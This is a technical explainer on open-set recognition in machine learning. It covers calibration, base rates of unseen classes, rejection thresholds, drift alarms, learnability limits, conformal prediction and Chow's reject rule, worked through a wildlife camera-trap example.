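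Suppose a camera-trap classifier labels ten photographs, five with 90% confidence and five with 60%, and gets four right in each group. It is overconfident by 10 percentage points in the first group and underconfident by 20 in the second, so the error is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15. The average confidence (75%) is only 5 points below the overall accuracy (80%) because the overconfidence and underconfidence partly cancel. The formula uses absolute values to prevent this cancellation.

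Guo and colleagues found that the networks of their day were mostly overconfident, and that a very simple correction usually worked best on images. Temperature scaling divides every class score by one constant $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax:

$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 evens out the probabilities, and one below 1 sharpens them. The designer chooses the $T$ that makes the true labels of a held-out set most probable. Dividing all the scores by $T$ keeps them in the same order, so the predicted labels and the accuracy don't change. With $T = 2$, the fox photograph with scores 4, 1 and 0 is still labelled a fox, but with a probability of 74% instead of 94%. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, temperature scaling cut the calibration error of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%.

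*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) finds that vision models, which used to be mostly overconfident, now tend to be underconfident, and that their calibration error falls when the images get worse. Corruption lowers their accuracy, which brings it closer to their confidence. Pretraining on a sensor's data doesn't guarantee good calibration. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared models pretrained on satellite images with general-purpose ones under 15 combinations of image corruption and severity, and the satellite models had the larger average calibration error in all 15.

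### Why calibrated probabilities fail on unseen classes

The held-out set contains only known classes, so the calibrated probabilities hold only if the input belongs to one of them. For a camera-trap image $x$,

$$P(\text{fox} \mid x) = P(\text{fox} \mid x, \text{known}) \times P(\text{known} \mid x)$$

Softmax and temperature scaling deal only with the first factor. If there is an even chance that the animal is outside the list, a perfectly calibrated 94% for "fox" means a 47% chance that the animal is a fox. No temperature can separate the raccoon dog from the fox, because the gaps between class scores are the same for both animals. With $T = 2$, both get 74% for "fox".

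Solkhan, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *SECURE-AI*, encountered this problem in a microphone-based cough detector. On 12,161 test recordings, temperature scaling reduced the gap between average confidence and accuracy from 16.5 to 2.6 percentage points. Even so, 1,269 of the 3,168 sounds that the calibrated detector reported as coughs were something else. Of 186 false alarms that one person listened to, 61% were speech, often people counting or reciting letters, and the network was confident about many of these. Solkhan and colleagues also measured the network's uncertainty by running it 20 times with random parts switched off, but when they kept only the half of the recordings with the lowest uncertainty, accuracy fell from 78% to 60%. Mahalanobis distance from correctly detected coughs worked better, separating real coughs from false alarms with an AUROC of 86%.

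### The base rate

The second factor, $P(\text{known} \mid x)$, depends on the base rate of unseen classes. Let $\pi$ be the base rate, and let $L$ be the number of times likelier a score is under unseen classes than under known ones. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{unseen} \mid \text{score}) = \frac{\pi L}{\pi L + (1-\pi)}$$

Take a range of high scores that contains half of the unseen detections in the reserve and 5% of the known ones, so that $L = 10$. Out of 10,000 detections a day, the numbers in that range are:

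| Base rate | Unseen, with such a score | Known, with such a score | Probability of unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 of 100 | 495 of 9,900 | 9% |
| 20% | 1,000 of 2,000 | 400 of 8,000 | 71% |

If 1% of photographs show unseen species, a score has to be 99 times as likely for an unseen species as for a known one before the odds are even. The same photograph with the same score therefore probably shows a known species in an ordinary year, but an unseen one after an influx of new animals.

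A model cannot learn the base rate of unseen classes from its training set, where their share is zero by definition. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) show in *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* that unlabelled recordings from the deployment are not enough either. The recordings are a mixture of known and unseen classes, and part of every known class can be counted as unseen without changing the mixture. If 1% of the reserve's detections come from unseen classes, exactly the same recordings would result from a reserve where 50.5% do, most of them from animals indistinguishable from foxes, badgers and deer. Such animals are implausible, but ruling them out requires an assumption.

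Methods commonly assume that some inputs are typical of a known class and never come from an unseen one. *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (2022) uses this kind of assumption to estimate the unseen share. Liu and co-authors object that such conditions fail even for ordinary bell-shaped classes, whose tails overlap everywhere, and that the estimates can then be biased. They instead assume a particular mathematical form for the ratios between class distributions, which allows overlap and yields confidence intervals for the share. It is hard to check whether an unseen class obeys that form. Both approaches also assume that the known classes look the same as in training, which would not hold in fog. *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (2025) shows that conditions sufficient when only the class frequencies change are not sufficient when the known classes'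 inputs also shift.

The more direct way to estimate the base rate is to have people label a random sample, but this is slow when unseen classes are rare. If the reserve's staff find 10 unseen animals in 1,000 random detections, the 95% confidence interval for the base rate is about 0.5% to 1.8%, and the 9% in the table could be roughly 5% to 15%.

Calibrating the "unseen" output directly does not avoid the base rate, as an example from radio shows. Radio fingerprinting identifies transmitters by small imperfections in their hardware. Draganov, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Open Set Recognition through Unsupervised and Class-Distance Learning*, trained a network on 100 known Wi-Fi devices and 200 stand-in unknowns, with an extra output $s$ for how likely a signal is to come from an unknown device. They calibrated it with Platt scaling, which fits two constants $a$ and $b$ on labelled examples:

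$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}}$$

Calibration lowered the cross-entropy, a penalty for misplaced confidence, from 0.683 to 0.441. Always answering 50% would score 0.693, so the raw output was almost worthless as a probability. Training with added noise lowered the raw cross-entropy to 0.571 but made little difference after calibration (0.437).

Draganov and colleagues checked the calibration on a sample in which half the signals came from unknown devices. A calibrated 90% probability that a signal is unknown in that sample would become 8% if only 1% of signals were unknown. Half of the sample's unknown signals came from the stand-in devices, which the network had been trained on, so the check probably overstates the network's performance on new devices.

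### Setting a threshold from known data

A threshold can be set on a score that is not a probability. The simplest method uses only known classes. It computes the rejection score for, say, 1,000 held-out detections, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and takes the 950th as the threshold. About 5% of known detections will score higher, so the system will wrongly reject about 5% of them, or 495 a day in the reserve. This method does not control the share of unseen detections that the system misses. The same threshold might catch 90 of the day's 100 unseen animals or only 5, depending on how closely they resemble the known ones.

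Even the false rejection rate is reliable only if the held-out data played no part in building the score. Solkhan and colleagues computed the mean and covariance for their Mahalanobis distance from correctly detected coughs in one half of the data, then chose the threshold that worked best on those same recordings. On the other half, the F1 score, which combines missed coughs and false alarms, dropped from 82% to 34%, and the share of coughs detected fell from 71% to 21%. The coughs used to compute the mean were closer to it, at an average distance of 30.8, compared with 44.7 for new coughs. Solkhan and colleagues conclude that thresholds do not transfer even between two halves of one dataset, but their own explanation suggests that reusing the recordings caused the drop. Choosing the threshold on a separate third portion of the data would probably have prevented most of it.

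Real changes in conditions are a separate problem because they can change the best setting. The best temperature for the cough detector was 8.57 on one collection of recordings and 3.62 on another. In face identification, *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) notes that the ideal threshold varies with the matching software, the operating conditions and the people photographed, so each deployment has to derive its own.

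### Stand-in unknowns and PostMax

To estimate how many unseen inputs a threshold will miss, designers need examples of unknowns, which they often take from the known classes. *Open-Set Vein Biometric Recognition with Deep Metric Learning* (2026) leaves some people out of the enrolled identities, treats their scans as unknowns and picks the threshold that performs best on the mixture of known and unknown scans. The reserve could likewise leave badgers out of the known classes and measure how many the system rejects. The result would predict how many raccoon dogs the system rejects only if raccoon dogs are about as hard to tell from the remaining species as badgers are.

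In *Learning for Transductive Threshold Calibration in Open-World Recognition*, Zhang, An and colleagues (2023) explain why such estimates go wrong in a related task, deciding whether two images show the same class from the distance between their features. Networks usually pack the classes they trained on into tight clusters and spread new classes more loosely. A distance threshold that suits the trained classes therefore separates many matching pairs in the new ones. The researchers use a second network to predict which pairs of inputs from the deployment match, then use those predictions to estimate the error rates at every possible threshold. This requires a batch of inputs from the new setting, but no labels for them.

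Cruz, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2024), in *Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement*, made the choice of threshold part of the test. Most comparisons of rejection scores average over all thresholds or pick one using the test data, neither of which an engineer can do in the field. Cruz and colleagues choose the threshold $\theta$ that maximises accuracy on known validation images and stand-in unknowns, then freeze it and apply it to different unknowns. The accuracy is

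$$A(\theta) = \alpha\, C(\theta) + (1-\alpha)\, U(\theta)$$

where $C$ is the share of known inputs that the system accepts and labels correctly, $U$ is the share of unknown inputs that it rejects, and $\alpha$ is the proportion of known inputs.

Cruz and colleagues also proposed a score, PostMax, which divides the top class score by the length of the feature vector. Dhamija and colleagues had found that unknown inputs produce shorter feature vectors than known ones, but Cruz and colleagues found that they produce longer ones on large modern networks. These longer vectors inflate the class scores of unknown images, and the division corrects for this. PostMax then converts the result to a number between 0 and 1 by comparing it with the scores of correctly classified training images, using an extreme-value distribution.

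When Cruz and colleagues set the threshold with hard stand-ins, chosen for their resemblance to the known classes, PostMax had the highest accuracy on all seven collections of new unknowns and with both networks tested. On one network, its lead over maximum softmax probability ranged from 0.1 to 7.8 percentage points. They then set the threshold with easy stand-ins and tested it on the hard unknowns. PostMax scored 63.4% against 67.3% for maximum softmax probability, although it still ranked the images better, with an AUROC of 77% against 73%. The threshold is therefore the most likely cause of the lower score. The proportions had also changed, from equal numbers of known and unknown images to about five unknowns for each known one. Cruz and colleagues identify the resemblance of the stand-ins to the real unknowns and the proportion of unknowns as the main influences on the quality of a threshold.

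They assume that an engineer usually has a rough idea of the proportion, which is optimistic for a wildlife reserve. The proportion also affects whether rejecting inputs improves accuracy. With equal numbers of known and unknown inputs, a threshold that wrongly rejects 5% of known inputs and catches half of the unknown ones loses at most 2.5 points of accuracy and gains 25. In the reserve, where $\alpha$ is 0.99, it loses up to 4.95 points and gains 0.5. Maximising plain accuracy there would mean rejecting almost nothing, so the operator has to give extra weight to missed animals from unseen classes.

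Later work has not removed the dependence on stand-ins. *SmoothOperator* (2026) avoids this accuracy measure because the measure needs a stand-in set, often from a different dataset. It instead reports how many known inputs a system names correctly at the threshold where 5% of unknown inputs are accepted as known. But finding that threshold requires examples of the same unknowns used in the test, an objection Cruz and colleagues had already raised about earlier work of this kind.

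### Estimating which decisions are wrong

A single threshold treats a sharp photograph of a strange animal and a blurred one of a fox alike if their scores match. Holistic uncertainty estimation, or HolUE, instead estimates how likely the system's decision is to be wrong, whether it accepted the input or rejected it. Erlygin (2024), in *Holistic Uncertainty Estimation For Open-Set Recognition*, developed it for recognising faces, voices and individual whales and dolphins. It combines the quality of the input with crowding among the known classes:

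$$P(c \mid x) = \int P(c \mid z)\, p(z \mid x)\, dz$$

Here $z$ is a position in feature space. The distribution $p(z \mid x)$ describes where the input $x$ might lie, and it is narrow for a clear image and wide for a blurred one. $P(c \mid z)$ gives the probability of each class at that position, including "unknown". In Erlygin's illustration, two clear inputs are equally far from their nearest class, but one is also close to a second class. That input has an uncertainty of 0.91, compared with 0.64 for the other.

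The calculation requires a prior probability for "unknown", which Erlygin assumes to be 0.5. HolUE then measures how far the evidence has shifted the class probabilities from their starting values; a small shift means the input provided little information. HolUE splits this measure into crowding and quality parts, and a small network learns from validation errors how to combine them.

Erlygin and Zaytsev (2026), in *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems*, applied HolUE to text. A request to a digital assistant can be vague, like a blurred image, or clear but halfway between ordering a ride and asking about traffic. They discarded the most uncertain decisions first and scored each method from 0, for doing no better than discarding at random, to 1, for discarding every error before any correct decision. On questions from Yahoo Answers, with the system set to accept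 10% of unknown inputs, HolUE scored 0.79. Quality alone scored 0.17, and the distance of the acceptance score from its threshold scored −0.18, which is worse than discarding at random.

Those figures are probably optimistic, because the combining network was trained on examples of the same unknown topics that appeared in the test. In an author-identification test that used entirely new writers as unknowns, HolUE scored 0.36 at the same setting, compared with 0.10 for quality alone. At the four looser settings, it beat crowding alone by only 0.03 to 0.08.

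### Noticing that the base rate has changed

A rejection threshold that suited last year's base rate of unknowns may not suit this year's. The operator cannot track accuracy directly, because nobody labels the inputs as they arrive. In *Automatic Open-World Reliability Assessment*, Jafarzadeh, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) tried to detect a rise in unknowns using only the scores, by comparing those of each batch of inputs with normal scores.

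Their baseline tracks the average of the top softmax probability, which should drop when unknowns arrive. A second method compares the whole distribution of these probabilities in the batch with the distribution in training, treating both as bell curves cut off at the ends of the scale. If the batch has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the training data have $m$ and $s$, the difference is

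$$D = \log\frac{s}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + (\mu-m)^2}{2s^2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

Suppose the training scores have a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.20. A batch with a mean of 0.78 and the same standard deviation gives $D = 0.005$. If the standard deviation also grows to 0.25, $D$ rises to 0.063, although the baseline would give the same result for both batches.

The third method uses the extreme value machine, a classifier that estimates from distances in feature space how likely an input is to belong to each known class. Let $u(x)$ be 1 minus the highest of these probabilities. The method counts only the amount by which $u(x)$ exceeds a limit $\Delta$, averages it over the $N$ inputs in the batch, and subtracts the most that the expected share $\rho$ of unknowns could contribute:

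$$\varepsilon = \max\Bigl(0,\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \max\bigl(0,\, u(x)-\Delta\bigr) - \rho\,(1-\Delta)\Bigr)$$

The method raises an alarm when $\varepsilon$ is large enough. It reacts only to an increase in unknowns, and the operator can set $\rho$ to the base rate the system was tuned for.

Jafarzadeh and colleagues tested the methods on streams of 4,000 photographs in batches of 100. The known photographs came from the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and the unknown ones from 166 other classes. Unknowns made up 1% of the first 2,000 photographs and between 2% and 25% of the rest, with 10,000 streams for each level. The second and third methods performed about equally well and far better than the average softmax probability. With batches of only 20 or 25, scores from the extreme value machine worked better than softmax scores. When the researchers set the alarm so that it never went off early,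 the best method still missed the change in 5.68% of the streams. Even a jump to 25% did not always trigger an alarm in the first batch after the change.

Small rises in the base rate of unseen inputs are hard to detect, partly because of chance. At a base rate of 1%, a random batch of 100 contains two or more unseen inputs 26% of the time, so one batch is not enough to establish that the rate has doubled, even with a perfect detector. Larger batches help but delay the alarm. If the reserve's threshold rejects 5% of known detections and half of unseen ones, a doubling of the base rate to 2% would raise the day's rejections from 545 to 590, an increase of about two standard deviations of chance variation.

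An alarm also does not show what caused it. In these tests, the known photographs always came from the same collection, and only the share of unknowns changed. In a reserve, however, fog or a new type of microphone could shift the scores just as much, so someone would have to inspect the detections to find the cause.

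## What can be proved about classes never seen?

A method trained only on examples of known classes cannot learn to reject unseen classes reliably unless its designer assumes something about how the two differ. Some guarantees are still possible, but they apply to averages over many inputs and hold only while new inputs resemble the labelled ones.

### Why examples of known classes are not enough

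*GradPCA* (2025) proves that for any detector and any distribution of known inputs, there is a distribution of unseen inputs on which the detector does no better than guessing. A useful detector has to accept some inputs. If every unseen input falls among those, the detector gets all of them wrong, so it is right at most half the time in a test with equal numbers of known and unseen inputs.

In a small example from Li and colleagues, inputs have a single feature, which follows a bell curve centred on 0 for known inputs and the same curve centred on 2 for unseen ones. A detector that rejects values far from 0 in either direction has an AUROC of 0.855, where 0.5 is guessing. A detector that rejects only high values scores 0.921. If the unseen inputs centre on −2 instead, the two-sided detector still scores 0.855, but the one-sided detector drops to 0.079. Known examples, however many, cannot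 show on which side the unseen inputs will appear.

Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, proved a more general result about classifiers that name known inputs but reject those that are unseen or likely to be mislabelled. The user chooses how close to the best possible system the result must come, and how small the risk of failure must be. The problem is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if some number of training examples is enough to meet those demands whatever the distributions of known and unseen inputs. No such number exists when all the examples come from known classes, unless the method has only one rejection rule to choose from.

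The theorem holds because the best rule depends on how common each kind of input is among unseen classes. Two reserves could supply identical training photographs, while the unseen species are raccoon dogs in one and parakeets in the other. A learning method would produce the same rule for both, although the best rules differ. No method can therefore be guaranteed to succeed in every reserve, though a method may still succeed in some.

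Franc and colleagues also found a way to supply the missing information, using unlabelled inputs from the deployment. They train a second classifier to tell these from the original training inputs. Known classes occur in both sets and unseen classes only in the deployment. If the sets are equally large, $q(x)$ is the probability that input $x$ came from the deployment, and $\pi$ is the base rate of unseen classes, then

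$$\frac{p_{\text{unseen}}(x)}{p_{\text{known}}(x)} = \frac{1}{\pi}\cdot\frac{q(x)}{1-q(x)} - \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

With ImageNet as the known data, they scored each method by combining the known images it mislabelled and the unknown images it accepted as known, so lower scores are better. Their method scored between 4.2% and 7.4% on five collections of unknown images, while the best older method on each collection scored between 6.8% and 17.0%.

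Half of the unlabelled images in that test were unknowns, which made the ratio much easier to estimate than it would be in the reserve. At a base rate of 1%, a photograph twice as typical of unseen species as of known ones has a $q$ of 50.25%, against 50% for a photograph equally typical of both. Few classifiers are accurate enough to detect that difference. The unknowns in the unlabelled set also came from the same collections as those in the test, so the method learns to recognize only the kinds of newcomer that have already arrived.

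### What further assumptions make possible

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, ask which assumptions make OOD detection learnable without any data on the unseen classes. They distinguish uniform learnability, where a designer can calculate in advance how many examples will be enough, from non-uniform learnability. Under the non-uniform standard, the method always reaches its target eventually, but the number of examples it needs varies from case to case and cannot be bounded in advance.

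Garov and Chaudhuri proved that, even when known and unseen inputs never coincide, no method can guarantee an error rate below $\pi(1-\pi)$ in all cases. For example, known bats might call at every frequency between 20 and 100 kHz except one exact value, which only an unseen species uses. No finite set of recordings would be enough to identify the missing value. At the reserve's base rate of $\pi = 1\%$, the bound is 0.99%, or 99 errors in 10,000 detections, compared with 100 from accepting everything.

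Stronger assumptions give better results:

| Assumption | Can a method learn to reject unseen inputs? | Can the designer know the sample size in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Known and unseen inputs never coincide | No | No |
| A gap of at least a stated width separates them | Yes | Yes, if the known inputs fit in a region of stated size |
| They never coincide, and the density of one of them changes no faster than a stated limit | Yes | Yes, under the same condition |
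| They never coincide, and the known inputs occupy a region without dents or holes | Not with two or more features | No |
| As in the row above, and the known inputs have a continuous density | Yes | No |

The method for the second row draws a ball around every known example, with the gap as its radius, and rejects whatever lies outside all the balls. No input from an unseen class can fall inside a ball, and false rejections become rarer as more examples fill the known region. But the method can need an enormous number of examples. If the known region is a cube ten gaps wide, covering it takes five balls with one feature and more than $10^{20}$ with 20 features. Real features usually occupy only a small part of such a cube, which reduces the number of examples needed by an amount that is hard to calculate.

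Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors do better than the theory implies because real data often have a helpful structure, such as a gap between known and unseen classes, and because the theorems cover the worst case while tests measure something closer to the average. Both explanations are plausible, but an operator cannot check whether there is a gap between foxes and a species nobody has recorded, and the gap is most likely to be missing for look-alikes.

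### Whether rejection scores measure newness

Li and colleagues object that the scores themselves do not measure whether an input is new. Scores based on uncertainty measure whether a network is unsure which known label applies, and scores based on features measure whether an input's features lie far from those of the training data. Ambiguous bat calls and the raccoon dog illustrate how these differ from newness. Their network classified airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, but Mahalanobis distance separated pictures of dogs from those classes with an AUROC of only 0.537, barely better than guessing.

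To test whether a better score could solve the problem, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on a network's features for examples of both known and unseen classes. No real operator could do this, because the unseen examples would not be available. Any errors that remain suggest that the features lack the necessary information. The known images came from ImageNet, and the hardest unknowns from ImageNet-OOD, a collection of other everyday categories. The oracle could not separate the two cleanly with any of four standard networks. Even with the largest version of DINOv2, a network pretrained on web images, its AUROC was more than 5 points short of perfect. Li and colleagues call this shortfall irreducible, which is slightly too strong, because a classifier with a curved boundary might do better than their linear one.

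The features often contain the information needed to detect unseen classes, but nobody can tell in advance which features matter. When Li and colleagues used the unseen images to pick the most useful directions in feature space, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on pictures of textures and on nature photographs from iNaturalist.

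### Replies to the critique

The scores can be useful even if they measure the wrong thing. At a threshold that accepts 95% of known images, an older network, ResNet-50, accepted 77% to 82% of the ImageNet-OOD images, depending on the score. The largest DINOv2 accepted 45% to 56%. Sending about half of the unseen inputs to a person is much better than sending none. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the scores sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks, but over 14 networks and three collections of unknowns, maximum softmax probability accepted an average of 66.5% of the unknowns.

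Benchmark results also depend on details that have little to do with unseen classes. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in how they were trained. Many detectors worked well with the usual training recipe but less well with others, so a published result may not carry over even to a network of the same design. Errors in a benchmark can also make detectors look worse than they are. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found that one benchmark included a training class among its unknowns. Correcting the error raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The same paper still found a gap between ordinary detectors and an oracle, which supports Li and colleagues on the main point.

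*GradPCA* offers another reply, that the practical aim is to find inputs on which the model is likely to fail rather than inputs that are new. This is a good answer for known classes under changed conditions. One of Li and colleagues' examples is a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It failed to flag about 95% of sentence pairs from a collection based on image captions. But the same three answers apply to those pairs, so accepting them may have been right. The reply does not help with unseen classes, because every known label is then wrong, so finding new inputs and finding the model's failures are the same task.

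A more promising reply is to train the network on stand-in unknowns, which give it information it lacks. Li and colleagues found that this improved detection on most of their collections of unseen classes, but not on handwritten digits, which looked nothing like the stand-ins. It also lowered accuracy on known classes by more than 10% under changed conditions, such as blurred or foggy pictures, because the network had learned to assign low confidence to too many inputs. Adding a class for "anything else" had a similar weakness. They trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It then rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed to reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes.

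Broad pretraining covers far more classes. Li and colleagues agree that it generally helps, but point out that the "unseen" classes in a test may have been in the pretraining data. Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD was drawn, were much better at detecting ImageNet-OOD images than networks without that pretraining, although their accuracy on known classes barely differed. This is a fair criticism of the test, but it matters less to a reserve. Pretraining on images of the world's mammals would include raccoon dogs even if the reserve's classifier has no label for them, and the features learned from those images may help to tell them from foxes. Pretraining helps less with things that did not exist when its data were collected, such as a new model of drone.

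The replies that work all use information from outside the known classes, as expected from the theorem of Franc and colleagues.

### Prediction sets and their coverage

For each input, conformal prediction gives a prediction set, a list of labels guaranteed to contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It works with any classifier and any data distribution, but it assumes that the data are exchangeable, which means that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely.

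The method needs $n$ labelled inputs that the classifier did not train on. Each gets a score $S_i$ that measures how badly its true label fits, for example 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave that label. For a new input, the method tries each label $y$ in turn, computes the score $S(y)$, and compares it with the others:

$$p(y) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : S_i \ge S(y)\}}{n+1}$$

The symbol # means "the number of". The prediction set contains every label for which $p(y)$ exceeds the permitted error rate $\alpha$. Suppose there are 99 labelled photographs and $\alpha$ is 0.1. A new photograph gets probabilities of 70% for fox, 25% for badger and 5% for deer, so the scores are 0.30, 0.75 and 0.95. If 40 of the 99 labelled photographs score at least 0.30, 12 score at least 0.75 and 3 score at least 0.95, the values of $p$ are 0.41, 0.13 and 0.04, and the set is fox and badger.

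The guarantee follows from exchangeability, which makes the true label's score equally likely to hold any rank among the 100 scores. The method drops the true label only if its score is among the ten highest, which happens 10% of the time. The resulting 90% coverage is an average over all inputs, so coverage can be much lower for a rare species or in fog.

The argument also requires that the true label be one of those the method tries. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, worked out what happens when it may not be. If $P_{\text{new}}$ is the probability that the next label is absent from the labelled data, then

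$$1-\alpha-P_{\text{new}} \;\le\; \text{coverage} \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\min\Bigl(\frac{1}{n+1},\; \alpha-P_{\text{new}}\Bigr)$$

Coverage can thus fall short of its target by as much as the probability of a new label. When new labels are more common than the permitted error rate, coverage cannot exceed $1-P_{\text{new}}$. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with a standard model in which the chance of a new label after $n$ observations is $\theta/(\theta+n)$. If $\theta$ and $n$ are both 100, the next label has a 50% chance of being new, so a nominal 90% prediction set contains the true label at most 50% of the time.

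In the reserve, where 1% of detections come from unseen classes, overall coverage would still be at least 89%, even though none of the day's 100 unseen detections would get a set containing the right answer.

### The Good-Turing estimate and the "joker" label

The probability of a new label can be estimated from the labelled data with a formula named after Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1953. If $M_1$ classes appear exactly once among $n$ labelled inputs, the estimate is

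$$\hat P_{\text{new}} = \frac{M_1}{n}$$

Suppose the reserve's staff label 1,000 random detections and find 12 species that appear exactly once. The chance that the next detection belongs to a species not yet in the sample is about 12/1,000, or 1.2%. To see why, imagine 1,001 detections in random order. The last one is new if its species appears nowhere else among them. Since every detection is equally likely to be last, the chance that the last one is new equals the expected share of detections whose species appears only once. Because 12 is a small count, it could easily have been 8 or 16 by chance.

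The estimate is the same for every photograph, so it cannot show which ones contain a new species. Conformal Good-Turing classification, the method of Xie and colleagues, therefore also looks at the features. It adds a "joker" to the prediction set, a label that stands for every class absent from the labelled data, unless there is good evidence that the input is not new. The evidence comes from comparing the input with the classes that appeared once, since these were new themselves when they arrived:

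$$\psi = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{once-seen inputs that look at least as familiar as the new one}\}}{n+1}$$

Here "familiar" means similar to the classes that appear at least twice. The method leaves out the joker if $\psi$ is no larger than $\alpha_{\text{unseen}}$, a share of the total error rate $\alpha$. A separate test, with its own share of $\alpha$, can remove all the known labels and leave only the joker. The ordinary prediction set uses the rest of $\alpha$. Xie and colleagues proved that the final set, which may include the joker, reaches the chosen coverage.

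With 12 once-seen species and an allowance of 0.5%, the method omits the joker when at most four of the 12 look as familiar as the new photograph, because 5/1,001 is just under 0.5%. On average, at most 0.5% of all detections will then be new species without a joker, which is 50 a day, or about half of the reserve's unseen detections. An allowance of 0.1% lowers the limit to 10 a day, but more photographs of ordinary foxes will carry a joker, and the theorem does not limit how many.

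If the allowance is too high, the system can miss every new species and still meet its coverage guarantee. With 12 once-seen species, $\psi$ can never exceed 13/1,001, or 1.3%. If the operator aims for 90% coverage and allots 1.5 of the 10 percentage points of permitted error to this test, the joker never appears. Xie and colleagues' automatic way of dividing the error rate favours small sets with few unnecessary jokers, so a reserve looking for rare new species should set the allowance itself.

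Xie and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with 2,000 labelled inputs and a target coverage of 90%, raising $\theta$ from 0 to 1,000. When $\theta$ is 1,000, a third of new inputs have labels not seen before, so ordinary prediction sets can reach at most 67% coverage. The sets with jokers stayed at or above 90% throughout. A second test used photographs of 2,000 celebrities, with between 2,000 and 6,000 labelled pictures and a target of 80%. The sets with jokers reached the target for every number of labelled pictures, while ordinary sets fell short when there were few labelled pictures and many faces were new.

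Xie and colleagues also changed how the labelled data are divided. Normally, a random part is used for training and the rest for computing the scores $S_i$. If the only photograph of a species is used for scoring, the classifier cannot learn that species. They kept all such photographs for training and reweighted the others to preserve the guarantee, which made the prediction sets considerably smaller. The proof does not apply to their automatic division of the error rate, because it requires allowances fixed in advance, but coverage held up in the tests.

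### When the world changes

All these guarantees fail if the new inputs are not exchangeable with the labelled ones. Suppose an influx of animals raises the reserve's base rate of unseen classes to 20%. Last year's sample would still give an estimate of 1.2%. Prediction sets without jokers could cover at most 80% of detections, whatever their stated level. Sets with jokers would also lose their guarantee, since the species seen once last year may look nothing like the new ones. Fog or a new microphone can also break exchangeability, even if no new species arrive.

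Camera traps can violate the assumption of independent observations even in an ordinary week, because they often take several pictures of the same animal. If every visiting species appears in at least three consecutive photographs, no species appears exactly once, and the Good-Turing estimate is zero no matter how many new species visit. Counting visits instead of photographs would remove most of this error.

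Xie and colleagues leave changing conditions and data that arrive sequentially while the list of classes grows to future work. For now, an operator can label a small random sample at regular intervals and recount the species seen exactly once. Each new estimate describes the reserve at the time of sampling, so it will lag behind a sudden change.

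## When should the system abstain, and what should it do instead of answering?

A system should abstain when answering would have worse consequences, on average, than not answering. This depends on how likely the answer is to be wrong, which the system's scores only partly indicate, and on what happens after the system abstains.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a correct label costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1 and an abstention costs $c$. If the most probable label is correct with probability $p$, answering costs $1-p$ on average. Abstaining is therefore cheaper when

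$$1-p > c, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p < 1-c$$

This is Chow's rule, which *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces to work that C. K. Chow published in 1957. If the reserve's staff spend 20 minutes correcting a wrong label and 4 minutes handling an abstention, then $c$ is 0.2, and the system should answer only when it is at least 80% sure. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the system needs to know only which side of 80% the probability is on, so it doesn't have to distinguish 88% from 96%.

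When some errors are worse than others, the rule compares $c$ with the expected loss of the best answer. Suppose the reserve is vaccinating badgers, so missing a badger has a loss of 5 and any other error has a loss of 1. A photograph has an 88% chance of showing a fox, a 10% chance of showing a badger and a 2% chance of showing a deer. "Fox" has the lowest expected loss of the three labels, at 0.10 × 5 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.52. The system should abstain, although an 88% chance would have been high enough to answer if all errors had a loss of 1.

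The rule is optimal only if the probabilities are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that other rules can do better when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. For example, a classifier that is overconfident about foxes but not about deer would need a higher threshold for foxes.

### The share of inputs answered and the error rate

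Raising the threshold reduces errors but leaves more inputs without an answer. Coverage is the share of inputs the system answers, and selective risk is the average loss on those inputs. If every error has a loss of 1, selective risk is the error rate. The table shows the trade-off for 1,000 invented detections from known classes, with calibrated probabilities.

| Lowest probability answered | Answered | Expected errors | Coverage | Error rate on answers |
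|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 600 | 6 | 60% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 800 | 26 | 80% | 3.3% |
| 70% | 900 | 56 | 90% | 6.2% |
| 50% | 1,000 | 106 | 100% | 10.6% |

Plotting the last column against coverage gives the risk–coverage curve. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) showed that an optimal system's error rate follows from how many inputs it rejects at each threshold. The expected errors in the table likewise come from the probabilities alone, without checking any labels, but this works only for known classes.

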